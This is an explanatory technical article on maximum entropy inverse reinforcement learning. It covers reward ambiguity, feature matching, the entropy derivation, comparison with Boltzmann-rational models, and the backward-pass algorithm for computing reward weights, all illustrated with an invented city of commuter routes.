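# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning: how it works, what it assumes about the expert, and where it has been used

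## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why does it have too many answers?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Arora and Doshi's (2018) survey defines it as modelling another agent's preferences from what that agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, a numerical score for each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed one approach to IRL, known as MaxEnt IRL, to model taxi drivers' routes. It began from the difficulty that far too many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which earlier researchers had already found.

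Researchers have two reasons to want the reward and not just a copy of the behaviour. First, a reward remains useful when circumstances change. If a bridge closes, knowing how a commuter weighs minutes against tolls lets someone work out the detour, which memorising the commuter's turns does not. Second, people find rewards hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a motorway driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and much else, and admitted that they themselves could drive competently but could not confidently put numbers on those trade-offs. Engineers in that position tend to adjust the reward by hand until the machine behaves as they wish.

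### A driver crossing a city

The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For a driver crossing a city, the state is the stretch of road the car is on, and the actions are the turns available at the next junction. The transition probabilities give the chance of ending up on each road after each action. On most streets the outcome is certain, but a driver who aims for an exit in heavy traffic may miss it. The reward is a number attached to each stretch of road, usually negative because driving uses time and fuel. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

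A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy, which for a driver is a route. A recorded trajectory is called a demonstration, and the person who produced it is called the expert, whether or not they are skilled. Many MDPs also have a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. Discounting keeps the total reward finite when behaviour never ends. The examples below are commutes, which end at the office, so γ can be 1.

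Features are the measurable properties of each step, such as its length in miles or whether it involves a left turn. Most early work on IRL assumes that the reward is linear in the features. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is a list of weights, then

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The observer knows the features and has to find the weights. A feature expectation is the total of one feature over a trajectory, averaged across trajectories. A driver who makes two left turns on half of mornings and four on the rest has a feature expectation of three for left turns.

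An invented city with three routes to the office is enough to show most of what goes wrong.

| Route | Miles | Left turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 8 | 0 |
| Middle route | 6 | 2 |
| City centre | 4 | 4 |

### Many rewards fit the same driver

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the inverse problem for MDPs in this form: given observed, optimal behaviour, extract the reward function. They first described the complete set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Label the actions so that the expert takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for that action, Pₐ the table for some other action a, R the list of rewards by state, and I the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

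(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the expected discounted total reward from each state onwards if the expert follows the observed policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the observed action lead to next states whose expected total is, on average, at least as high as for any alternative action.

These inequalities have no constant term, so they have many solutions. Setting every reward to zero satisfies all of them, multiplying any solution by ten gives another, and adding two solutions gives a third. In the well-known all-zero case, every policy earns a total of zero, so every policy is optimal. A constant reward has the same effect when all trajectories have the same number of steps, and *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists constant rewards as the standard example in the literature.

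Ruling out the all-zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit the driver's behaviour. Suppose the driver in the invented city takes the ring road every morning, and the reward falls by a for each mile and by b for each left turn. The ring road then scores −8a, the middle route −6a − 2b and the city centre −4a − 4b, so the ring road is optimal whenever b is at least as large as a. A left turn might be as bad as one mile or as bad as a hundred. The value of a can even be negative, since a driver who enjoys every mile and is indifferent to left turns would take the same road.

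This driver would do the same thing every day, so watching for another year would not help. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell observed in 1998 that the problem remains even for someone with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Mathematicians call this kind of problem ill-posed.

Ng and Russell chose among the many possible rewards by adding preferences of their own. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, describes two of them. The first favours rewards that make the observed action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, with a cap on the size of the rewards. The second penalises large rewards, which pushes most states to a reward of exactly zero. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can handle both together. The first preference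 counts against the all-zero reward, which gives the observed action no lead. The penalty favours the all-zero reward, and a heavy enough penalty makes it the answer again. Both preferences also come from the analyst. The driver's behaviour doesn't show, for example, that left turns are as bad as the cap allows. Ng and Russell accepted that other rules might work as well, and they named the assumption of optimal behaviour as a problem for later work.

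### Matching averages instead of finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng lowered the aim. They stopped asking for the expert's true reward and asked for a policy that earns as much as the expert under that reward, whatever it happens to be. This turns out to be possible without knowing the weights at all. Write μ(π) for the feature expectations of a policy π, with discounting where there is any, and E for an average over trajectories. Then

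expected total reward of π = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π),

so if μ(π) = μ(expert), then w · μ(π) = w · μ(expert) for every w.

The weights stay the same along the route, so they come outside the average, leaving the average miles and left turns, which an observer can measure. A policy that matches the driver's averages therefore does exactly as well as the driver under the driver's own weights.

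The result also holds approximately when the match is inexact. If the two sets of feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, then the total rewards differ by at most ε. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the loss grows in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss. The weak point is the choice of features. A driver who takes the middle route to stop at a bakery has a reason that miles and left turns do not capture, so a policy that matches only those two averages may skip the bakery.

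To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts a list with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every listed policy by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert an advantage of more than ε over every listed policy. Some mixture of the listed policies then comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one policy from it at random at the start of each trip and keeps to that policy until the end.

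Abbeel and Ng tried this in a simulated motorway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. In the polite style, the demonstrator spent about 60 percent of the time in the right-hand lane and had no collisions. The learned policy also spent about 60 percent of its time there and had almost no collisions. The match was rougher for the style of hitting as many cars as possible. The demonstrator spent about 47 percent of the time in each of the middle and right lanes, while the learned policy spent 32 percent in the middle and 58 percent on the right. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score the results against, so they picked each final policy by inspection. They noted that their guarantee covers only performance, so the weights the algorithm uses along the way need not be the expert's.

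### Why matching does not settle the matter

Suppose a driver's morning trips in the invented city average six miles and two left turns. The driver could produce those averages by always taking the middle route, by alternating between the ring road and the city centre, or by taking each of the three routes a third of the time. Any plan that uses the ring road and the city centre equally often, and the middle route the rest of the time, gives the same averages.

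Abbeel and Ng proved that all of these plans earn the same total under every linear reward, so a robot that only has to perform as well as its teacher can use any of them. The choice does matter for predicting the driver, because the probability of meeting the car on the middle route tomorrow can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the plan. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that, in general, one policy can be optimal for many rewards, and many policies produce the same feature expectations. When the expert behaves imperfectly, matching those expectations generally requires a mixture of policies, and many mixtures will match. Abbeel and Ng had offered no principle for choosing among them.

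Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, took another way out. They worked on route planning for outdoor robots and wanted weights that would make a planner reproduce a human's example paths, including on maps it had never seen. Their method requires each demonstrated route to beat every alternative by a margin, and the margin grows with how different the alternative is:

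w · f(demonstrated route) + slack ≥ w · f(other route) + loss(other route).

Here f gives a route's feature totals. The loss might count the places that the other route visits and the demonstrated one does not, so a route that differs by one side street has to score only slightly worse, while a route through the wrong half of the city has to score much worse. The slack is a permitted shortfall in this margin, which the method penalizes. The method chooses the weights that minimize the combined penalty on slack and weight size. This makes the all-zero reward less attractive, because it gives every route the same score and so leaves no margin.

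This worked well on the problem it was built for. Trained on one example path along a road in a satellite image, the planner kept to roads in a separate region, and it learned to stay among trees from a path that did so. Ratliff and colleagues also objected to feature matching, because matching every feature expectation means performing about as well as the expert under every linear reward at once. They thought it was a strong assumption that this was possible. They wanted only to imitate the expert's behavior and took no position on whether the expert had a reward.

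The method has trouble when no reward makes the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, as with the driver who always takes the middle route. That route's miles and left turns are exactly halfway between those of the other two routes, so its score is also halfway between theirs, whatever the weights. If it scores higher than the ring road, it scores lower than the city centre by the same amount. When both alternatives have the same loss, the optimal solution sets all the weights to zero, which is the degenerate answer the margin was supposed to exclude. The same happens with a driver who alternates evenly between the ring road and the city centre.

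The exact tie here comes from using a small example, but Ziebart and colleagues argued that the underlying situation is common. People drive imperfectly, and a planner's map omits things that matter to them, so the recorded routes are often not the best under any reward the model can express. Maximum margin planning also yields a best route but no probabilities, so it cannot represent a driver who takes the ring road on two mornings out of five.

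### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

The missing ingredient came from information theory. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a bet on heads is usually right. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, and it falls as the probabilities become more uneven.

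Holmes's *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* recounts how the physicist Edwin Jaynes came across Claude Shannon's work as a graduate student and saw in it a general method of inference. In 1957 Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which says to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with what one knows. Someone who knows nothing about a coin, for example, should give heads and tails equal probability. Any distribution with lower entropy would assume a regularity for which there is no evidence. Applying the principle requires first deciding what counts as an outcome, because spreading probability evenly over whole routes is not the same as spreading it evenly over the turns at each junction.

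Ziebart and colleagues applied this to the driver by asking which distribution over routes an observer should believe, given that many reproduce the driver's average miles and left turns. The routes are the outcomes, and those averages, called feature expectations, are the known facts.

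## How does maximum entropy select one model of behaviour?

Suppose the driver's trips in the invented city average five miles and three left turns. The driver might split the mornings evenly between the middle route and the city centre, or take the ring road one morning in four and the city centre on the others. Both habits give these averages. Of all the distributions over routes that match the averages, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy.

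### Deriving the formula

Write τ for a route, f(τ) for the list of its feature totals, P(τ) for its probability and c for the observed averages. The problem is to

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = c and Σ P(τ) = 1,

where the sums run over every possible route. The logarithms here are natural ones, which only changes the units of entropy.

The standard tool for such problems is the method of Lagrange multipliers. It multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, adds the results to the quantity to be maximised, and looks for the point where the slope is zero. Let θ be the list of multipliers for the features, one each, and λ the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. The combined expression, the Lagrangian, is

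L = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − c) + λ (Σ P(τ) − 1).

Setting its slope with respect to the probability of a single route to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0, and so P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) × exp(λ − 1).

The last factor is the same for every route, so all it does is scale the probabilities until they add up to one. Dividing by the total does the same job:

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ)).

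Z is the partition function. Entropy is a strictly concave function of the probabilities, so it has a single peak. Because the constraints are also linear, only one distribution solves the problem. For the driver in the invented city, that distribution is the last row of this table.

| Distribution | Ring road | Middle route | City centre | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of two routes | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
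| Ring road one morning in four | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| Maximum entropy | 11.6% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 1.30 bits |

The formula gives every route some probability, so it cannot exactly match the most extreme averages. A driver who averages eight miles and no left turns must be taking the ring road every day, but no finite multipliers give that route a probability of exactly 1. Analysts therefore require the averages to match only within a small tolerance.

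The derivation also assumes that the outcome of each action is certain. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that the formula needs changing when chance affects where an action leads.

### Why the multipliers are reward weights

The exponent θ · f(τ) is the route's total under a linear reward with weights θ, so the multipliers are the weights w that IRL sets out to find. (In a short abstract that preceded the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues put a minus sign in the exponent, which turns the weights into costs.)

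The derivation did not assume that the driver wanted anything. The multipliers were introduced to enforce the match, and the reward is an interpretation of them. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reading, in which the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising. This reading works because, with θ fixed, the only parts of the Lagrangian that depend on the probabilities are the expected reward, the entropy and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Whether people really choose this way is an empirical question.

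Two routes with the same total reward have the same probability. When the rewards differ, Z cancels and the ratio depends only on the difference:

P(route 1) / P(route 2) = exp(R(route 1) − R(route 2)).

A route with one more unit of reward than another is e times as likely, or about 2.72 times, and a route with two more units is about 7.39 times as likely. In the table, the city centre route is 2.3 times as likely as the middle route, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.83.

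This removes some of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. Multiplying every weight by ten now makes the best route far more probable, so the model's averages no longer match the driver's. The data therefore determine the scale of the reward. The all-zero reward makes all routes equally likely, so it fits only a driver whose averages are those of someone choosing at random.

The data determine a single distribution, but not necessarily a single set of weights. In the invented city, miles and left turns add up to eight on every route, so adding the same number to both weights changes every route's total equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore determine only the difference between the two weights.

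A driver who takes the middle route every morning has the same feature averages as someone who picks among the three routes at random. The maximum entropy distribution therefore gives each route a probability of one third, even after a thousand mornings on the middle route. Adding a feature that distinguishes the middle route, such as whether it passes the bakery, would fix this. The distribution is noncommittal only relative to the features the analyst chose to match.

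Z must also be finite, but a road map with loops contains infinitely many routes. Ziebart and colleagues note that Z always converges when trips have a maximum length or when later rewards are discounted. It can fail to converge when trips end at a destination with no limit on their length, even if every road has a negative reward. Suppose the number of possible routes doubles with each extra step, and each step has a reward of −k. The routes of n steps then contribute about 2ⁿ × exp(−kn) to the sum, which shrinks as n grows only if k is larger than log 2, or about 0.69. If k is smaller, each long route is improbable, but there are so many that together they outweigh the short ones. If the demonstrations reach their destination in finitely many steps, the weights that fit them must keep Z finite.

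### Maximum likelihood gives the same answer

Most researchers now meet the method in another form. They start from the exponential formula and choose the weights that make the recorded trips as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. With m demonstrations, the average log-likelihood is

(1/m) Σ log P(τᵢ) = θ · c − log Z(θ),

because averaging the routes' feature totals gives c. The slope of log Z with respect to θ is the model's own feature expectation, so the slope of the whole expression is

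c − Σ P(τ) f(τ).

The gradient is zero exactly when the model's averages equal the driver's. The log-likelihood is concave, so any such point is a maximum, and it gives the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the driver's averages. Substituting that distribution's formula into the definition of entropy gives log Z(θ) − θ · c, which is the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed. In the example, the best average log-likelihood is −1.30 bits.

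This equivalence holds only within the exponential family, the distributions of the form exp(θ · f)/Z. If the recorded mornings were split evenly between the middle route and the city centre, a model that copied those frequencies would score −1 bit, better than the maximum entropy model. But it could not predict routes on a new map, where the recorded routes do not exist.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still states the method as the reward of the demonstrations minus log Z. Matching feature averages makes sense only if the reward is linear in the features, but Gleave and Toyer point out that one can also maximise the likelihood for a non-linear reward. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits its reward function this way. It compares the average slope of the reward with respect to its parameters, instead of the average features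 that the linear method compares.

### The smallest worst-case loss

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a more concrete argument for Jaynes's principle, which can look like a matter of taste. They trace the argument back at least to work by Topsøe in 1979.

A forecaster gives a probability to each route a driver might take tomorrow. The log loss is a penalty equal to −log of the probability given to the route the driver takes. In bits, the loss is 1 if that probability was 50 percent, 2 if it was 25 percent, and infinite if it was zero.

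Suppose the forecaster knows only that the driver averages five miles and three left turns. Forecasting an even split between the middle route and the city centre costs 1 bit a day if that is the driver's habit. If the driver instead takes the ring road one morning in four, the average loss is infinite. The maximum entropy forecast costs an average of 1.30 bits in both cases. In fact it costs 1.30 bits for any habit with those averages, since the expected loss is

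−Σ P(τ) (θ · f(τ) − log Z) = log Z − θ · c

whatever the driver's true distribution P, as long as its averages are c.

No other forecast can guarantee an expected loss as low as 1.30 bits. Expected loss is lowest when the forecast matches the distribution that outcomes follow. If the driver follows the maximum entropy distribution, any other forecast has an expected loss above 1.30 bits, so its worst case is worse.

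Grünwald and Dawid do not take sides on the principle itself. They note that planning for the worst case has problems of its own, and that maximum entropy inference can conflict with Bayesian updating, the usual rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Commuters do not choose routes to make forecasts fail, so guarding against the worst possible habit may be too cautious. Grünwald and Dawid also show that other penalties lead to other definitions of entropy, so there is less reason to use Shannon's for a navigation app that only needs to name the right route. The guarantee also assumes the averages are known, which a few recorded trips cannot ensure. Within those limits, the guarantee is an advantage over an arbitrary choice among matching distributions. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended it to environments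 with random outcomes.

### Three routes from A to B

The main alternative at the time assigned probabilities to single actions. In this Boltzmann-rational model,

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a)),

where Q*(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The number β is the inverse of the temperature. A small β makes the modelled expert nearly random, and a large one makes it nearly optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines the model with the advantage, which is Q* minus the value of the best action in that state. The probabilities come out the same, because the subtraction is equal for all actions. The model remains in wide use, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse it alongside optimal behaviour and the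 causal version of maximum entropy.

Ziebart and colleagues compared it with their own model on a small road network. Three routes with the same total reward lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share their first road and then split, while route 3 is direct. MaxEnt IRL gives each route a probability of 1/3.

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the driver at A chooses between two roads. The best route along each has the same reward, so each road has probability 1/2. Routes 1 and 2 share a road until a later junction, where the two options are equally good, so each route gets 1/4. Route 3 has no later junction, so it gets 1/2. On the return trip, all three roads leave from B, so each route gets 1/3. The probabilities therefore depend on where the junctions are, even when the driver is indifferent between the routes.

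MaxEnt IRL can also describe the driver's choice at each turn. It weights each road at A by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes that begin with it. The shared road leads to two routes and the direct road to one, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The models differ because Q* reflects only the best route beyond each turn.

The effect is more serious when rewards differ slightly, because the best route may no longer be the most likely one. If β is 1 and route 1 earns an extra 0.3 units of reward, making it the best of the three, the Boltzmann-rational model gives it a probability of 33 percent and the direct route 43 percent. MaxEnt IRL gives route 1 40 percent and the others 30 percent each.

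Language researchers already knew this problem as label bias. *Conditional Random Fields*, a 2001 paper by Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira on labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence, illustrates it with a model that reads "rib" or "rob" one letter at a time. After the "r", the model divides its probability between two branches, one for each word. Each branch has only one way to continue, so it passes on all its probability whatever the next letter is. If "rob" was slightly more common in training, the model therefore always chooses "rob", even when the word is "rib".

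Their remedy, the conditional random field, scores each complete sequence and normalises once over all of them, so a late letter can lower the probability of a whole branch. MaxEnt IRL scores and normalises complete routes in the same way, and Ziebart and colleagues describe it as an extension of conditional random fields to planning. They add that fitting weights to the action-by-action models can mean maximising a function with several peaks, whereas the function for their model has only one when outcomes are certain.

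Normalising over whole routes also has a drawback. If the three routes start out equal and the rewards of routes 1 and 2 are each lowered by 0.5, the direct route becomes the best. MaxEnt IRL gives it a probability of 45 percent, more than either of the other routes. But the road shared by routes 1 and 2 gets the remaining 55 percent, so the model's most likely first turn is onto the road where every route is worse. The Boltzmann-rational model never gives a worse action a higher probability than a better one.

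MaxEnt IRL counts every distinct route as a separate outcome, however much two of them overlap, so a probability of 1/3 for each route may not be right for a human driver. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a square they pass, the driver may think of them as one route. It would then be better to predict 1/4 for each of those two and 1/2 for route 3.

### One reward, not a distribution over rewards

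Textbooks sometimes misdescribe what the method produces. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the method looks for "a distribution over reward functions", but their equations give a distribution over trajectories and a single list of weights. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces maximum entropy methods in similar terms before describing the 2008 model correctly.

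The entropy in MaxEnt IRL measures uncertainty about which route the driver will take, not the analyst's uncertainty about the weights. Suppose one observer watches four trips and another watches four hundred, and both record averages of five miles and three left turns per trip. The basic method gives both observers the same weights and the same distribution over routes, and nothing in the result shows that the first observer had far less data.

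Bayesian IRL produces a distribution over rewards. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. The distribution stays spread over many rewards after four trips but usually narrows after four hundred. The calculation needs a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, and Ziebart and colleagues note that an early version used the Boltzmann-rational model. Keeping track of every plausible reward takes a lot of computation. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in relatively simple settings, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

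## How are the reward weights computed from demonstrations?

To fit MaxEnt IRL, a program starts with a guess at the weights, usually zero, and computes the feature averages the model would produce with them. It then adjusts the weights to bring these averages closer to the expert's, and repeats. The adjustment is simple arithmetic, but the model's averages take most of the computation because they depend on every route the expert could have taken.

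### Following the gradient

The program climbs the average log-likelihood, θ · c − log Z(θ), where c is the list of the expert's averages. As before, its slope, or gradient, is the expert's feature expectation minus the model's. The model's part comes from log Z(θ), because differentiating each exponential in Z multiplies it by f(τ):

slope of log Z(θ) = (1/Z) Σ f(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) = Σ P(τ) f(τ).

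If the expert makes fewer left turns than the model expects, the gradient for left turns is negative, and the program lowers their weight.

On a map even simpler than the invented city, three routes to the office contain 0, 1 and 2 left turns and are otherwise identical. The driver averages 0.5 left turns per trip. At θ = 0 the routes are equally likely, so the expected number of left turns under the model is 1.0 and the gradient is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. A gradient step of size 1 changes the weight to θ = −0.5. This lowers the expected number to about 0.68, and further steps close the remaining gap to the driver's average.

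| Steps taken | θ | Left turns expected by the model | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| 2 | −0.68 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −0.76 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| Solution | −0.834 | 0.50 | 0 |

Ten steps bring θ to within 0.001 of the solution, where the routes have probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. On a map this small, algebra gives the same answer. If x stands for exp(θ), matching the driver's average requires 3x² + x − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is x = 0.434. This shortcut isn't available on larger maps. Step size also matters, because with steps of size 5, θ would keep jumping back and forth across the solution.

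The program cannot get stuck on a lower peak, because the log-likelihood has only one. Raising θ shifts probability towards routes with more left turns, so the model's expected number of left turns goes up. It goes up at a rate equal to the variance of that number under the model,

slope of Σ P(τ) f(τ) = Σ P(τ) f(τ)² − (Σ P(τ) f(τ))²,

and a variance is never negative. The gradient is the driver's fixed average minus this rising number, so it falls as θ increases and can cross zero only once. With several features the peak may have a flat top, as in the invented city, where only the difference between the two weights matters.

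This argument requires the reward to be linear in the weights, a condition that *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states explicitly. It also requires actions to have deterministic outcomes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the likelihood may not have a single peak when outcomes are random.

### When demonstrations are few

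Suppose an analyst has recorded four trips, none of which includes a left turn. No finite weight θ can bring the model's average number of left turns to zero, so the program would keep lowering θ indefinitely. The model would end up predicting from just four trips that the driver never turns left.

Regularisation prevents this by subtracting a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. A common penalty is b|θ|, where b is a positive number the analyst chooses. If the model's average at θ = 0 differs from the recorded average by less than b, the best weight is zero. Otherwise, the best weight makes the two averages differ by exactly b. With b = 0.1, the four trips without a left turn give θ = −2.38, and the model's average is 0.1 left turns per trip. For the driver who averages 0.5, the same penalty moves the weight from −0.834 to −0.64.

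Ziebart and colleagues justify the penalty with a 2006 result by Dudík and Schapire. Allowing the model to miss each average by a set amount is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of that average's weight, and the penalty is heavier when the average is less certain. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, can guide the choice of allowance. After 400 trips with between 0 and 2 left turns each, the recorded average is within 0.14 of the true one with at least 95 percent confidence. After four trips the margin is 1.36, which is large enough to keep the weight at zero.

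Adding features increases the margin only slightly, because the margin grows with the logarithm of the number of features. With 22 features of the same range, the number Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, the margin after 400 trips rises from 0.14 to 0.18. Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with margin-based methods, which rely on techniques that scale in proportion to the number of features.

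For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many trips roughly halve the error. They measure error in a way that gives little importance to differences that barely affect behaviour, such as adding the same number to both weights in the invented city. The result holds even if no weights reproduce the expert exactly; the estimates then approach the best-fitting weights. They prove this for a closely related objective, which is the same as maximum likelihood when outcomes are certain.

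### Adding up routes without listing them

The model's averages can be computed by listing every route when there are three routes, but not for a city's road network. Ziebart and colleagues' map of Pittsburgh had more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, or about three options at the end of each segment. A driver who has made 20 such choices could have followed any of about 3.5 billion routes, and each further choice roughly triples that number.

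Transport researchers have usually dealt with this by generating a few plausible routes for each trip and giving all the others a probability of zero. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, warn that this can bias the estimates. Generating the routes requires guessing the travel costs, and the guesses generally differ from the costs the analyst is trying to find.

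The 2008 algorithm includes all the routes by working backwards from the goal, one step at a time. It gives each state s a number Z(s), the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes from s to the goal. At the goal Z is 1, because no reward remains to be collected and exp(0) = 1. For every other state,

Z(s, a) = exp(reward of the step) × Z(next state), and Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a),

where the sum runs over the available actions. If many routes pass through a junction, the program works out their shared remainder once and reuses it.

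In the left-turn example, suppose the driver can go straight from the start to the office or turn left towards a second junction. From there, going straight and turning left both lead to the office. At the solution, a left turn multiplies a route's exponentiated reward by 0.434 and going straight multiplies it by 1. The backward pass gives

Z(second junction) = 1 + 0.434 = 1.434,

Z(start) = 1 + 0.434 × 1.434 = 1.623.

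The value at the start is the partition function, which equals the sum over the three routes, 1 + 0.434 + 0.189 = 1.623. At θ = 0, the backward pass would give 2 and 3, the number of routes from each point.

The algorithm then finds the probability of each action by dividing Z(s, a) by Z(s). At the start, the driver goes straight with probability 1/1.623 = 0.616 and turns left with probability 0.384. At the second junction, the probabilities are 0.697 for going straight and 0.303 for turning left. Multiplying the action probabilities along each route gives route probabilities of 0.616, 0.384 × 0.697 = 0.268, and 0.384 × 0.303 = 0.116, which agree with the gradient calculation.

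A forward pass turns these probabilities into state visitation frequencies, the expected number of times the driver passes through each state on a trip. The frequency is 1 at the start and 0.384 at the second junction. The expected number of left turns is 0.384 from the start plus 0.116 from the second junction, or 0.5. This equals the driver's average, so the gradient is zero and the program stops. At any other weight, it would update θ and run both passes again. Ziebart and colleagues used an update that multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, which has an effect similar to the penalty on absolute size.

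The logarithm of Z(s) is the soft value of state s. Ordinary planning methods also work backwards from the goal, but they give each state the value of its best action. The soft value replaces this maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so every action contributes and better ones contribute more.

One sweep of the backward pass uses each transition on the map once, or about 900,000 small calculations for Pittsburgh. The program needs many sweeps for each destination and must repeat them after every update of the weights. Ziebart and colleagues saved time by considering only a fixed set of reasonably good routes. Later work has extended the approach to a worldwide road network.

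The method also needs a list of all the states and knowledge of where each action leads, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The states of a robot arm can't be listed if its joints can take any angle. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) identifies the partition function as the main computational challenge in such problems, and researchers often estimate it by sampling.

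### Routes with loops

A road map with loops has no natural order in which to work backwards, because a junction's value can depend on itself. Suppose the second junction also has a detour that contains four left turns and leads back to the same junction. At the solution above, one lap of the detour multiplies a route's exponentiated reward by 0.434⁴, or about 0.036, so

Z(second junction) = 1.434 + 0.036 × Z(second junction).

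The 2008 algorithm handles loops by repeating the backward sweep a large, fixed number of times. Each repetition adds one step to the routes, so the result approaches the true sum but always leaves out the longest routes. Solving the equation directly gives the full sum, 1.434 / (1 − 0.036) = 1.487.

Zimmermann and Frejinger regard MaxEnt IRL as equivalent to recursive logit, a route-choice model that transport researchers developed independently. The difference they describe is that recursive logit finds the values for a whole map by solving a system of linear equations. A technique called decomposition handles all destinations with one system.

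The equations have a valid solution only when Z is finite. At θ = 0 the detour's multiplier is 1, so the equation becomes Z = 2 + Z, which has no solution, and a program that starts from zero weights would fail on this map. At θ = 0.1 the solution is −4.28, which is invalid because Z is a sum of positive numbers. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) treats this problem as a serious obstacle, because a search over weights may pass through values with no valid solution. Discounting later rewards makes repeated sweeps converge faster but also changes what the fitted weights mean.

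Zimmermann and Frejinger collected computing times from published applications. Recursive logit took about an hour to fit 14 weights to cyclists' routes on a network of 42,384 links. It took 96 hours to fit 12 weights to trips by several modes of transport on a network of 127,873 links. For the cyclists, a version that accounts for similarities between overlapping routes took 336 hours. The studies used different hardware and data, so these times are only rough orders of magnitude.

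### An exact method for trips of limited length

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) showed that the published algorithms do not always compute the model's feature expectations exactly. The 2008 algorithm uses one set of action probabilities for the whole trip. If trips have a maximum length, the exact probabilities also depend on how many steps remain, since a driver with two steps left cannot finish a route that needs five.

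Their formal proof uses an unusual environment in which every state is equally likely to come next, whatever the agent does. The 2008 algorithm and a 2010 revision both predict that the agent will visit all states equally often. This is realistic, because no agent could change how often it visits each state in this environment. The 2008 formula for random environments gives a different prediction, because it assigns extra probability to trajectories that happen to pass through high-reward states.

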